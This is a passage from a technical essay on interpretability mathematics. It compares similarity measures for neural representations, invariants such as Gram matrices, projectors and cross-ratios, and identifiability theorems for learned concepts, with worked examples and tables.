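If Q must be a permutation, the formula gives a one-to-one matching distance, which is sensitive to individual neurons. Khosla and Williams extend it to layers of different sizes with their soft matching distance. Each of the N neurons in the first layer has a weight of 1/N, which can be split among several neurons in the second layer, and each of the M neurons there must receive a total weight of 1/M. The distance is the square root of the smallest weighted sum of squared differences between columns. A related score uses correlations between columns instead, and for layers of equal size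 it is the mean correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

The next table compares (r, s) with four transformed versions, assuming that redness and size are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

| (r, s) becomes | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Soft matching correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (r, 3s) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1 |
| (r, −s) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45-degree rotation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
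| Shear, (r, r + s) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

For someone comparing atoms, the first row is a perfect match and the last two are not. Only the soft matching correlation reflects this. CKA scores the rescaled atoms slightly lower than the sheared ones and gives the rotated ones a perfect score. The soft matching correlation also falls to 0 when one atom changes sign, which is right for ReLU features but wrong for atoms whose sign is arbitrary. The second row would score 1 with absolute correlations, as in the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

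### Turning a group into a distance

A similarity score is not automatically a distance. A distance between equivalence classes must be zero exactly when two representations are equivalent, must be the same in both directions, and must satisfy the triangle inequality, so that the direct route from X to Y is never longer than the route through a third representation Z. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, prove that

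d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖_F, with T in the group G,

has all these properties if G consists of rotations and reflections. G doesn't have to contain all of them. Permutations qualify, and so do permutations with sign changes.

The argument uses the fact that T preserves lengths. For symmetry, ‖X − YT‖ = ‖XT⁻¹ − Y‖, and T⁻¹ is also in the group, so it makes no difference which network we transform. For the triangle inequality, let T₁ be the best transformation from Z to X and T₂ the best one from Y to Z. Applying T₂ and then T₁ takes Y towards X, and

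‖X − YT₂T₁‖ ≤ ‖X − ZT₁‖ + ‖ZT₁ − YT₂T₁‖ = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

The last step can drop T₁ from the second term only because T₁ preserves lengths. T₂T₁ belongs to the group, so d(X, Y) is at most the left-hand side.

The proof fails if G includes scalings, because the smallest gap between X and a multiple of Y depends on the length of X, while the smallest gap between Y and a multiple of X depends on the length of Y. Linear regression has a similar problem, since its score depends on which network predicts the other. Williams and colleagues therefore standardise the representations first. To ignore all affine maps, they whiten the data, which removes correlations between directions and gives each direction a variance of 1. After whitening, two linearly equivalent representations differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the theorem applies. To ignore permutations and positive scalings, it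 is enough to scale each column to length 1 and then minimise the distance over permutations.

Williams and colleagues turn mean CCA into a distance by taking the arccosine of the mean correlation. Earlier work used 1 minus the mean correlation as a dissimilarity, which can violate the triangle inequality. For the three vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees in the first section, 1 minus the cosine is 0.23 for each neighbouring pair but 0.83 for the outer pair, which is more than the other two combined. The angles themselves satisfy the inequality, since 40 plus 40 is 80. In a collection of image networks, Williams and colleagues found that about 10% of randomly sampled pairs violated the inequality under a regularised version of the uncorrected score. Such violations can mislead clustering methods, which assume that two networks close to a third are also fairly close to each other.

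They also found that looser relations need more inputs before the measured distance converges. For 512 neurons, scaling each neuron separately has 512 free parameters, a rotation has 130,816 and an invertible linear map has 262,144. Fitting that many parameters on a small sample can make unrelated networks look similar.

### Which relation is right

Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring all invertible linear maps because the next linear layer can undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues object that these maps don't all affect training in the same way. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, and networks with different initial weights develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores the scale of each direction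 misses this similarity.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer in 99.3% of cases and mean CCA in 1.4%. In a second test with Transformers, the architecture of most language models, all the measures identified a fair number of the matching layers, and one version of CCA was among the best. So CKA's large advantage may be specific to the first kind of network.

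For a claim about what information can be decoded from two models, the right relation is linear or affine, since it preserves what a probe can read. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested whether two models use the same algorithm with a measure based on how well linear maps turn each model's activations into the other's. They built 600 small Transformers that check by six different methods whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four methods based on sorting had an average agreement of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the two based on counting. The weakness of the linear relation is that a network may not use everything a probe can decode. Hayne and colleagues, cited by Karasan, found that common similarity measures can follow decodable information more closely than the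 information a network uses.

Claims about geometry, such as which inputs a model places close together, require the two sets of vectors to match up to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. These transformations don't change CKA, which the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists among the most widely used measures.

A claim that two models share individual features requires their concept vectors to match up to permutation and scaling, and the scales should be positive if the codes can't be negative. A high CKA or CCA score can't support this claim, because the rotated atoms above score 1 on both. Khosla and Williams tested whether separately trained networks agree on individual axes, using the neurons of image classifiers with different initial weights. They rotated one network's activations in steps and measured the soft matching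 correlation with the other network at each step. The correlation was highest without rotation and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, and even between networks with different architectures or training data. The neurons therefore agree better than chance, though far from perfectly.

A likely reason is that ReLU prevents most changes of coordinates that mix neurons. In Karasan's language models, the weights can absorb a rotation of the activations, so the activations lack this constraint and the result for image classifiers may not carry over.

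## Standard forms and invariants

Once we have chosen a relation, we still have to check whether two given sets satisfy it. We can't try every transformation, because there are infinitely many linear maps and the number of possible orders grows very quickly. Instead, we can compare standard forms or invariants. A standard form is one agreed member of each equivalence class, and an invariant is a quantity that is the same for every member of a class. For example, we can check whether 6/9 equals 10/15 by reducing both to their standard form, which is 2/3 each time, or by comparing their decimal values, which are an invariant. An invariant is complete if it differs between any two classes, and only a complete invariant can prove that two sets are equivalent. The number of atoms is an invariant but not a complete one, because two sets of ten atoms may not be equivalent.

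### The standard form in the identifiability proof

To prove their main theorem, which is about recovering concepts from filtered datasets, Rajendran and colleagues put every description of the data into a standard form in four steps. They assume that the filtering errors are Gaussian, with a width σᵢ that depends only on the atom.

1. Apply an invertible map T that sends the n atoms to the first n coordinate axes. Such a map exists because the atoms are linearly independent. The first n coordinates of Tz are then the evaluations of the input.
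2. Divide coordinate i by σᵢ, so that every error has variance 1.
3. Subtract from each coordinate the mean of its valuations, so that the valuations of each atom add up to zero over the datasets.
4. Reverse the sign of a coordinate if its first non-zero valuation is negative.

In step 3, the preprint uses the mean of each row of the table of valuations, where each row is a dataset. "Row" must be a mistake for "column", because a later step of the proof requires each atom's valuations to sum to zero.

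To test the procedure on the redness and size example, suppose one dataset selects redness 2, another selects size 5, and a third selects redness 6 and size 1. The error has width 2 for redness and 1 for size. In the second description, the new size was 2 · (old size − 1) and the new redness was −(old redness + 1). The valuations change in the same way, and the width for size doubles. Each cell of the table shows the evaluation of the input z = (2, 1, 3), followed by the atom's two valuations in brackets.

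| | Redness, first description | Redness, second description | Size, first description | Size, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 3 (2, 6) | −4 (−3, −7) | 4 (5, 1) | 6 (8, 0) |
| After step 2 | 1.5 (1, 3) | −2 (−1.5, −3.5) | 4 (5, 1) | 3 (4, 0) |
| After step 3 | −0.5 (−1, 1) | 0.5 (1, −1) | 1 (2, −2) | 1 (2, −2) |
| After step 4 | 0.5 (1, −1) | 0.5 (1, −1) | 1 (2, −2) | 1 (2, −2) |

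The two descriptions now agree on both concepts. The sign rule works only if an atom has at least two different valuations, since otherwise step 3 makes them all zero. The theorem's assumptions guarantee this condition.

Only the order of the concepts is still free. The second description, for example, still lists size first. We could also fix the order by sorting the atoms by the datasets in which they appear, because the theorem assumes that for any two atoms, some dataset filters on one and not on the other. The proof relabels the atoms instead.

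Every description is equivalent to its standard form and produces the same datasets, so the proof only has to show that two standard forms are equivalent if they fit the same data. Suppose any two descriptions X and Y fit the same data. Then X is equivalent to its standard form, that form is equivalent to Y's, and Y's form is equivalent to Y. The relation is symmetric and transitive by Lemma 3, so X is equivalent to Y, and the proof doesn't need to construct a map between them directly.

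This method needs valuations and error widths. A sparse autoencoder provides neither, so for dictionaries we need something we can compute from the vectors alone.

### The Gram matrix and the projector

Let A be the matrix whose n rows are the atoms, each with d coordinates. The Gram matrix AAᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of atoms. A rotation or reflection R turns A into AR, and since RRᵀ is the identity,

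(AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ.

The Gram matrix is also complete for these transformations, meaning that two sets with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection. *Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014) contains a short proof. Suppose two sets that span the space have the same Gram matrix, and choose d atoms of one set that form a basis. The corresponding atoms in the other set have the same lengths and angles, so some rotation or reflection maps the basis to them. Every other atom is determined by its inner products with the basis, so the same map takes it to its corresponding atom.

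A general invertible map changes the inner products. The invariant is then the projector

P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ,

which exists if A has full column rank, that is, if the atoms span the space. If S is invertible and we replace A by AS, the factors cancel:

AS(SᵀAᵀAS)⁻¹SᵀAᵀ = ASS⁻¹(AᵀA)⁻¹(Sᵀ)⁻¹SᵀAᵀ = P.

For the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the rows of P are (2, −1, 1)/3, (−1, 2, 1)/3 and (1, 1, 2)/3. The map from (x, y) to (3x − y, −2x + y), which we used for the reading vectors of cat and happy, turns the atoms into (3, −2), (−1, 1) and (2, −1). Their squared lengths change from 1, 1 and 2 to 13, 2 and 5, but P stays the same.

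P projects onto the space of lists of evaluations that activations can produce. In the example, these are the lists whose third entry is the sum of the first two. In *A characterisation of projective unitary equivalence of finite frames*, Chien and Waldron (2013) state the general result that two sets have the same projector exactly when their atoms satisfy the same linear dependencies, which happens exactly when an invertible map takes one set to the other. A basis has no dependencies, so its projector is always the identity matrix. This again shows that testing for a match up to an invertible map can't distinguish between two sets with the same number of independent atoms.

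If a permutation matrix Π reorders the atoms, A becomes ΠA. The Gram matrix becomes ΠAAᵀΠᵀ and the projector becomes ΠPΠᵀ, so the rows and columns of both are reordered in the same way. Swapping the second and third atoms in the example gives a projector with the rows (2, 1, −1)/3, (1, 2, 1)/3 and (−1, 1, 2)/3. Eigenvalues don't depend on the order of the atoms, but they can't distinguish these projectors, because every n × n projector of rank d has d eigenvalues equal to 1 and n − d equal to 0.

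Reversing an atom changes the sign of its inner products with the others but leaves a product around a cycle, such as ⟨a₁, a₂⟩⟨a₂, a₃⟩⟨a₃, a₁⟩, unchanged, because each atom in the cycle appears twice. Chien and Waldron prove that the products around cycles of all lengths determine a set up to rotations, reflections and sign changes. Cycles of up to three atoms are enough if no two atoms are orthogonal, but may not be enough otherwise. A real version of one of their examples starts with (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and adds either (1, 0, 0, 1) or (−1, 0, 0, 1). Both sets have the same products for all cycles of up to three atoms, but the product around all four is 1 for the first set and −1 for the second. No rotation, reflection or sign change can match the sets, because the atoms in the first are linearly dependent (a₁ + a₃ = a₂ + a₄) and those in the second are independent.

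A practical weakness of the projector P is that each entry depends on all the atoms, through AᵀA. If we double the first atom in the example, the entry for the other two rises from 1/3 to 4/9, although neither has changed. Adding or removing an atom can have the same effect. Two SAEs that share only some of their atoms can therefore have projectors that differ in the entries for the shared atoms, while their Gram matrices agree on those entries.

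### Atoms with free scales

The usual relation for dictionaries allows each atom to be rescaled separately, and neither matrix is invariant under this rescaling. Only the line through the atom and the origin then matters, which geometers call a point of projective space. *Conformal blocks and rational normal curves* (2010) describes sets of these points as matrices up to an invertible map and a separate scaling of each vector, which is the description we need.

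With free scaling, any set of d + 1 atoms in general position in d dimensions is equivalent to any other such set. General position means that every d of the atoms are linearly independent. A linear map therefore exists that sends the first d atoms to the coordinate axis vectors. It sends the last atom to some vector (c₁, …, c_d), where no cᵢ is zero, because otherwise this atom would be a linear combination of only d − 1 of the others. Dividing each coordinate i by cᵢ turns the last atom into (1, …, 1), and rescaling the other atoms turns them back into the axis vectors. Every such set therefore has the d axis vectors and (1, …, 1) as its standard form.

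The argument relies on allowing negative scales. If only positive scales are allowed, as with ReLU codes, the set (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) is not equivalent to (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1). The three atoms in the second set add up to zero, but those in the first do so only if (1, 1) is given a minus sign, and neither an invertible map nor positive scaling can change that.

From d + 2 atoms on, there are differences that no map or scaling can remove. We can count them. The atoms have nd coordinates in total. An invertible map has d² free parameters and the scales have n, but multiplying all atoms by the same number counts as both, so we have to add one back:

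nd − d² − n + 1 = (d − 1)(n − d − 1).

*Counting point configurations in projective space* (2026) gives two cases that agree with this formula, in which d + 1 points form a single class and d + 2 points leave d − 1 parameters. For the dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions that Bricken and colleagues studied, the formula gives 511 · 3,583 = 1,830,913 invariants. If two dictionaries of this size matched exactly, we could not explain the match by our choice of map and scales.

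The smallest interesting case is four atoms in two dimensions, which have one invariant. By the argument above, we can turn the first three atoms into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and rescale the fourth to (1, t). Write [ij] for the determinant of the matrix with rows aᵢ and aⱼ. The cross-ratio is

[14][23] / ([13][24]) = t · (−1) / (1 · (−1)) = t.

Each atom appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so its scale cancels. An invertible map multiplies all four determinants by the same number, which also cancels.

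Reordering the atoms does change the cross-ratio. Swapping the first two gives 1/t, swapping the first and third gives 1 − t, and swapping the second and third gives t/(t − 1). The 24 possible orders produce only six expressions:

t, 1/t, 1 − t, 1/(1 − t), t/(t − 1), (t − 1)/t.

For t = 2 these are 2, 1/2 and −1, each of them twice. For t = 3 they are 3, 1/3, −2, −1/2, 3/2 and 2/3. The two lists have no number in common, so the set with t = 2 is not equivalent to the set with t = 3 in any order. To avoid comparing lists, we can compute

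(t² − t + 1)³ / (t²(t − 1)²),

which has the same value for all six expressions. It is 6.75 for t = 2 and about 9.53 for t = 3.

The cross-ratio extends to higher dimensions. *A version of Kapranov's Chow quotient and smooth moduli space* (2025) defines one for five points in a projective plane by choosing one point as the centre and taking the cross-ratio of the four lines from it to the others. For atoms in three dimensions, this adds the central atom as an extra row in each of the four determinants.

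All these invariants test for exact equivalence. Even t = 2 and t = 2.01 are not equivalent, so for learned atoms we also need to measure how close two sets are.

### The cost of an unknown order

The Gram matrix and the projector remove the unknown map, but we still have to find the order of the atoms. We can treat either matrix as a graph with one point per atom, labelled with its diagonal entry, and a line between every two points, labelled with the matrix entry for that pair. Two sets then match if we can rearrange the points of one graph so that all its labels match the other's, which is the graph isomorphism problem. Bremner, Dutour Sikirić and Schürmann, in *Polyhedral representation conversion up to symmetries*, prove that two sets of vectors match up to an invertible map and reordering exactly when the graphs of their projectors are isomorphic. They use this to find the symmetries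 of polyhedra with the program nauty, which works well in practice.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism. Babai's algorithm has the best general bound, 2^O((log N)^c) time for N points and some constant c, according to Ishizuka (2026), in *The Closure of LCD-to-GI Reductions via Generalized Inner Products*. This is far less time than trying every ordering of the points.

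Matching vectors up to rotation and order is also at least as hard as graph isomorphism. Any graph can be turned into a set of vectors by giving each vertex a vector with one coordinate per edge, which is 1 if the edge touches the vertex and 0 otherwise. The inner product of two different vectors is then 1 if an edge joins their vertices and 0 if not. The Gram matrix therefore determines the graph, so a method that could match the vectors of two graphs would also decide whether the graphs are isomorphic.

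Coding theorists found the same connection for error-correcting codes, which are subspaces over a finite field. They ask whether two codes are the same after reordering the coordinates. *Permutation Code Equivalence is not Harder than Graph Isomorphism* (2019) reduces this question to graph isomorphism for most codes. As Ishizuka explains, the reduction uses the same projector and fails if AᵀA has no inverse. For our atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), AᵀA has determinant 3, which is zero modulo 3. Over the real numbers, AᵀA is invertible whenever the atoms span the space, so the problem can't arise.

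Unknown signs add little difficulty. *A Survey on Code Equivalence* (2026) reduces code equivalence with unknown signs to signed graph isomorphism, which is as hard as ordinary graph isomorphism. For real atoms, unknown signs can be handled by adding the negative of every atom to both sets, because a linear map that matches the doubled sets also matches the original sets up to sign.

The problem is harder when each vector may have its own positive scale. Bremner and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm for this case. *Computing symmetry groups of polyhedra* (2012) does give algorithms for projective symmetries, but notes that symmetries with fixed scales are easier to compute.

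For learned concepts, the worst case matters less than noise. Matrix entries from two training runs never agree exactly, so we can't use software that tests for exact isomorphism. If the two sets share a coordinate system, we don't need the graphs, because we can compare the vectors directly and find the order by Hungarian matching.

### Partial standard forms in practice

Researchers often remove only some of the freedom. The simplest choice is to scale every vector to length one. This assumes that length carries no information and that the two sets use the same coordinates, up to a rotation. Normalising is unstable for very short vectors. If a vector has length 0.01 and its coordinates contain errors of the same size, the normalised vector can point in almost any direction.

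Whitening leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined. Williams and colleagues use it to compare whole layers. Bremner and colleagues apply it to the atoms in their proof, replacing each atom a by (AᵀA)^(−1/2)a. The Gram matrix of the new atoms is the projector P of the old ones. If we whiten with the covariance of the activations instead, the covariance must be invertible, and every direction counts equally, however little the activations vary along it.

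Whitening is unstable for the same reason. Suppose the activations have variance 1 along the first axis and 0.0001 along the second. Whitening multiplies the second coordinate by 100. The writing vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are less than one degree apart before whitening, but they become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. If the 0.01 was an estimation error, that error causes the entire 45-degree difference. Leaving out directions with low variance prevents this, but then the result depends on the original coordinates again, because a change of coordinates can turn a direction with low variance into one with high variance.

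The causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) is a form of whitening for the output of a language model. The coordinates there are arbitrary, as we saw, and so is the ordinary inner product of two token vectors γ and γ′. The causal inner product replaces it by

⟨γ, γ′⟩_C = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes, we get the same result if we first multiply the token vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and then take the ordinary inner product. The formula has the same form as an entry of the projector P, with the vocabulary in place of the atoms. If we multiply all token vectors by an invertible matrix A, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ and all factors of A cancel. And since the covariance comes from the vocabulary, adding or removing a concept doesn't affect the others, as it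 would with the projector.

Park and colleagues wanted an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to. Suppose the token vectors have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Two concepts with the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) then have an ordinary cosine of 0.6, but their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1/1 = 0.

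For a change λ in the context vector, the corresponding squared length is λᵀ Cov(γ) λ, which is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the changes λ makes to the token scores. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tries both this length and the ordinary one. It estimates a concept's direction by taking the difference between each pair of activations, dividing it by its length, and adding up the results, so the choice of length determines how much weight each pair gets.

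The causal inner product also lets us convert reading vectors into writing vectors. At the output, a token direction γ reads a concept, and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ is a context direction that writes it. This conversion works in all coordinates because the covariance changes along with them. It is therefore consistent with Yao and colleagues' proof that no fixed conversion can work in all coordinates.

All this assumes that correlations over the vocabulary reflect which concepts are separable. The covariance weights every token equally, however rare it is in actual text. It can also have very small eigenvalues, which bring back the instability described above. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the causal inner product is defined for the fixed token vectors, not for the activations, which depend on the input. The paper proposes a different inner product for activations that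 makes a dictionary's atoms orthogonal to each other. In an overcomplete dictionary, the atoms can be only approximately orthogonal, since d dimensions have room for at most d orthogonal atoms.

*Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps to align representations. If it captures the natural geometry of concepts, whitening each space with its token covariance should make it easier to map concepts from one language to another with a rotation. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the directions given by the token covariance did not measurably improve alignment over randomised directions with the same spectrum. The experiment only tested alignment between languages, so whitening might still help to match concepts between separately trained models. The invariance of the causal inner product follows from algebra, but this experiment gives no evidence that its geometry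 is better for alignment than another.

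## When training determines the concepts, and up to what

Standard forms and invariants help us decide whether two given sets of concepts are equivalent. Whether we should expect two training runs to produce equivalent sets depends on how tightly the data and the training objective constrain the model. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameters θ always produce different distributions, so that p_θ′ = p_θ implies θ′ = θ. Neural networks never satisfy this definition, because we can swap two neurons, together with their connections, without changing the output. The usual solution is to require only that parameters producing the same distribution be equivalent under a stated relation, rather than equal.

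### Two grades of identifiability

Most results establish one of two relations between two models' representations. Under linear identifiability, a single invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. The stricter relation allows only permutation and scaling, so each coordinate of one representation is a multiple of a single coordinate of the other. In *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) call these relations weak and strong, and credit Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) with introducing linear identifiability.

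The linear grade allows shears and rotations, which can mix redness and size, so two runs must match at the strict grade to support the claim that they found the same atoms.

Nelson and colleagues also distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. A method is statistically identifiable if independent runs agree, and structurally identifiable if each run recovers the true factors behind the data. If every run recovers the truth up to an equivalence relation, any two runs are equivalent by symmetry and transitivity. The converse fails because two runs can agree on a wrong answer. We can measure agreement between runs on any model, but recovery only where we know the true factors.

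The theorems in this section assume that the model fits its data perfectly or almost perfectly, and usually that the data is unlimited. They don't show that gradient descent will find such a model.

### Next-token prediction fixes the last layer up to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove linear identifiability for models that compute

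p(y | x) = exp⟨f(x), g(y)⟩ / Σ exp⟨f(x), g(y′)⟩,

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the activation at the last layer, y is the next token and g(y) is its token vector. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form, and so do ordinary image classifiers.

If we compare two tokens u and v, the denominators cancel and the logarithm removes the exponentials:

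ln(p(u | x) / p(v | x)) = ⟨g(u) − g(v), f(x)⟩.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of u against v. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, assigns the same probabilities. Its log-odds are then the same too, so

⟨g′(u) − g′(v), f′(x)⟩ = ⟨g(u) − g(v), f(x)⟩.

This is one equation for f′(x), which has M coordinates, so we need M pairs of tokens. We put the M difference vectors of the first model into the columns of a matrix L, and those of the second into L′. All M equations together are L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

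f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x) = A f(x).

The same token pairs work for every text, so A doesn't depend on x. (In the paper, the last formula for A has lost a transpose, which doesn't affect the result.)

For example, suppose the first model has three tokens with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its activation is (3, 1). The log-odds of the second and third tokens against the first are 3 and 1. If the second model has token vectors (0, 0), (3, −2) and (−1, 1), its activation (x, y) must satisfy 3x − 2y = 3 and −x + y = 1 to give the same log-odds. The only solution is (5, 6), the same point that T maps (3, 1) to in the cat and happy example.

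In that example, we could change the coordinates at a language model's output without changing any probability. The theorem proves the converse, that f can change in no other way. The token vectors can also change by a shift. Adding the same vector to all of them multiplies every exponential in the formula by the same factor, which cancels. Roeder and colleagues define linear identifiability by f′ = Af and g′ = Bg, but the second equation holds only after we fix this shift, for instance by setting one token's vector to zero. Otherwise, only the differences between token vectors correspond linearly.

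The diversity condition requires L and L′ to be invertible, which is possible only with at least M + 1 labels. A classifier with 1,000 labels and 2,048 neurons in its last layer fails this condition, because the differences between its label vectors span at most 999 dimensions. Activations can vary in any way in the other 1,049 dimensions without affecting the output, so the activations of two equally good classifiers may be unrelated there. Language models usually have enough labels, because they have far more tokens than dimensions. Roeder and colleagues argue that exact linear dependence among the differences between label vectors has probability zero when the weights start from random values.

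The result implies that if ⟨a, f(x)⟩ gives a concept's value in one model, the inner product with A^(−T)a gives the same value in the other. So if two language models assign the same probabilities, a concept is linear in the last layer of both or of neither. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, which is partly why *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* uses last-layer activations, citing Marconato and colleagues (2024) for the theory.

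The argument also works without softmax. Chen and colleagues consider a network that predicts numerical targets for several tasks, using a shared d-dimensional representation h(x) and a weight vector for each task. If two such networks make the same predictions, then Wh(x) = W′h′(x), where each row of W and W′ holds one task's weights. Suppose d tasks have linearly independent weight vectors in at least one of the networks, say the first. This requires at least as many tasks as the representation has dimensions. If we keep only those d tasks' rows, then h(x) = W⁻¹W′h′(x). If the values of h(x) span the whole space, W⁻¹W′ must be invertible, because otherwise they would all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

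### When the outputs agree only approximately

Two separately trained models never assign exactly the same probabilities. If e(x) is the list of differences between their log-odds for the M token pairs, the derivation gives

f′(x) = A f(x) + (L′ᵀ)⁻¹e(x).

The last term can be large even when e(x) is small. Suppose the token differences in the second model are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). Moving the second coordinate of an activation by 5 then changes the log-odds by only 0.05, which would raise a probability of 50% to 51.2%. This L′ is invertible, so the diversity condition holds, but the outputs depend only weakly on the second coordinate.

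Log-odds can also differ greatly between models with almost the same training loss. Suppose a token's true probability is one in a million and a model assigns it one in a hundred million. Its log-odds against a common token are too low by about 4.6, but the average loss rises by less than 0.000004. Correcting the error would therefore barely lower the training loss, yet the equation above may turn the error into a large difference between activations.

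A small difference in loss doesn't guarantee that two models are nearly linearly equivalent, so this has to be tested empirically. Roeder and colleagues trained two word models with two-dimensional representations on the same text, then fitted a linear map that brought the two sets of points close together. They also report that models get closer to linear equivalence with more data, larger networks and longer training.

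### How filtered datasets separate the atoms

To get from the linear grade to the strict one, we need information that distinguishes the atoms, which the distribution of the inputs may not contain. If redness r and size s are independent and have the same normal distribution with mean zero, then (r + s)/√2 and (s − r)/√2 are also independent and have that distribution, so we can't tell from any amount of data which pair is the original. Classical independent component analysis, which recovers independent signals from linear mixtures, avoids this problem by requiring signals that are not normally distributed. For nonlinear mixtures, Chen and colleagues cite proofs that recovery is impossible in general without some further observation about each input.

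In the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues, this further observation is which dataset an input came from, the general collection or one of the filtered ones. We again compare log-odds, this time of a filtered dataset against the general collection. The density p(z) of the general collection cancels, so it can have any form. With Gaussian filtering errors of width σ, each atom a that the dataset filters on at the value b contributes

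−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)²/2σ² = −⟨a, z⟩²/2σ² + b⟨a, z⟩/σ² − b²/2σ².

The squares let us detect mixing. If a dataset filters on redness alone, the log-odds depend only on r, and no filter on r + s, r − s or both can produce this. But a dataset that filters on both atoms contributes r² + s², which a rotation doesn't change, so if every dataset filtered on both, we couldn't tell redness and size from a rotated pair. This is why we assumed in the previous section that for any two atoms, some dataset filters on the first and not on the second, though we don't need to know which datasets these are.

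The other main assumption concerns the linear terms. Let σ = 1 and take the three filtered datasets from the previous section, which select redness 2, size 5, and redness 6 with size 1. Apart from constants, their log-odds are

ℓ₁ = −r²/2 + 2r,
ℓ₂ = −s²/2 + 5s,
ℓ₃ = −r²/2 − s²/2 + 6r + s.

In the combination ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₃ = 4s − 4r, the squares cancel and both atoms remain. The theorem requires some combination with this property, and it also requires the patterns of squares in the datasets to have rank n, where n is the number of atoms. If there are only n patterns and they have rank n, no combination of them cancels, so there must be at least n + 1 filtered datasets, or n + 2 datasets including the general collection. This many is typically enough. If every set of n patterns from the n + 1 is linearly independent and the selected values are drawn at random from a continuous distribution,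 the assumption holds with probability one. The proof sets the log-odds of two descriptions equal, differentiates, and solves the resulting linear equations.

An argument adapted from earlier work by Khemakhem and colleagues requires 2n + 1 datasets, because we solve for each atom's evaluation and its square separately. That means five datasets instead of four for two atoms, and 201 instead of 102 for a hundred. In our example, we could solve for them separately if we added a fourth filtered dataset that selects redness 3, since its log-odds minus ℓ₁ equal r plus a constant.

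More importantly, neither number depends on the dimension of z. If z has 1,000 dimensions and we care about five atoms, seven datasets are enough, whereas methods that try to recover all of z need about 1,000 datasets. Rajendran and colleagues suspect that even n + 1 datasets may be enough under suitable assumptions, but a proof would probably need more advanced algebra.

They tested the result on artificial data with known atoms. They drew each z in the general collection from a mixture of Gaussians and used a linear or nonlinear function to turn it into an observation. They then trained a neural network, whose last layer had the same form as the log-odds above, to distinguish each of the n + 1 filtered datasets from the general collection. The table gives averages over five seeds. R² measures recovery up to a linear map. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures recovery up to permutation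 and scaling, and is the average absolute correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

| Atoms n | Dimension of z | Function | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | linear | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3 | nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | linear | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4 | nonlinear | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | linear | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 8 | nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With two atoms, the network came close to the strict grade. With four, R² was still high but the MCC was 0.87, about the same as the 0.85 for the sheared atoms in our comparison of similarity measures. The network had apparently found the right space but still mixed the atoms somewhat. The theorem applies to a perfect fit to unlimited data, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that the strict grade is harder to reach in practice than the linear one. The experiment included no competing method, and four atoms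 is a small number.

### Varied tasks and classes

Tasks can take the place of filtered datasets. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the target of each task is a weighted sum of some of the factors. The remaining factors are spurious: they depend on the target, with a different strength in each task. Which factors are spurious can also change from task to task. The method first trains a shared network on all tasks, which determines the factors up to a linear map. It then freezes the network and fits a model of this causal structure, which determines the factors up to permutation and scaling. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier methods that relied on sparsity used more than 100,000 tasks in their experiments.

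Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the assumption that concepts are linear and use differences between classes to identify them. Suppose sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from the three shark concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the two turtle concepts, but not from each other. Separating those two would require a class that has only one of them. If the classes differ enough, all concepts that depend on the class can be separated. If they don't, the guarantee still holds for the concepts that the available comparisons separate, whereas most other theorems apply to all concepts or to none.

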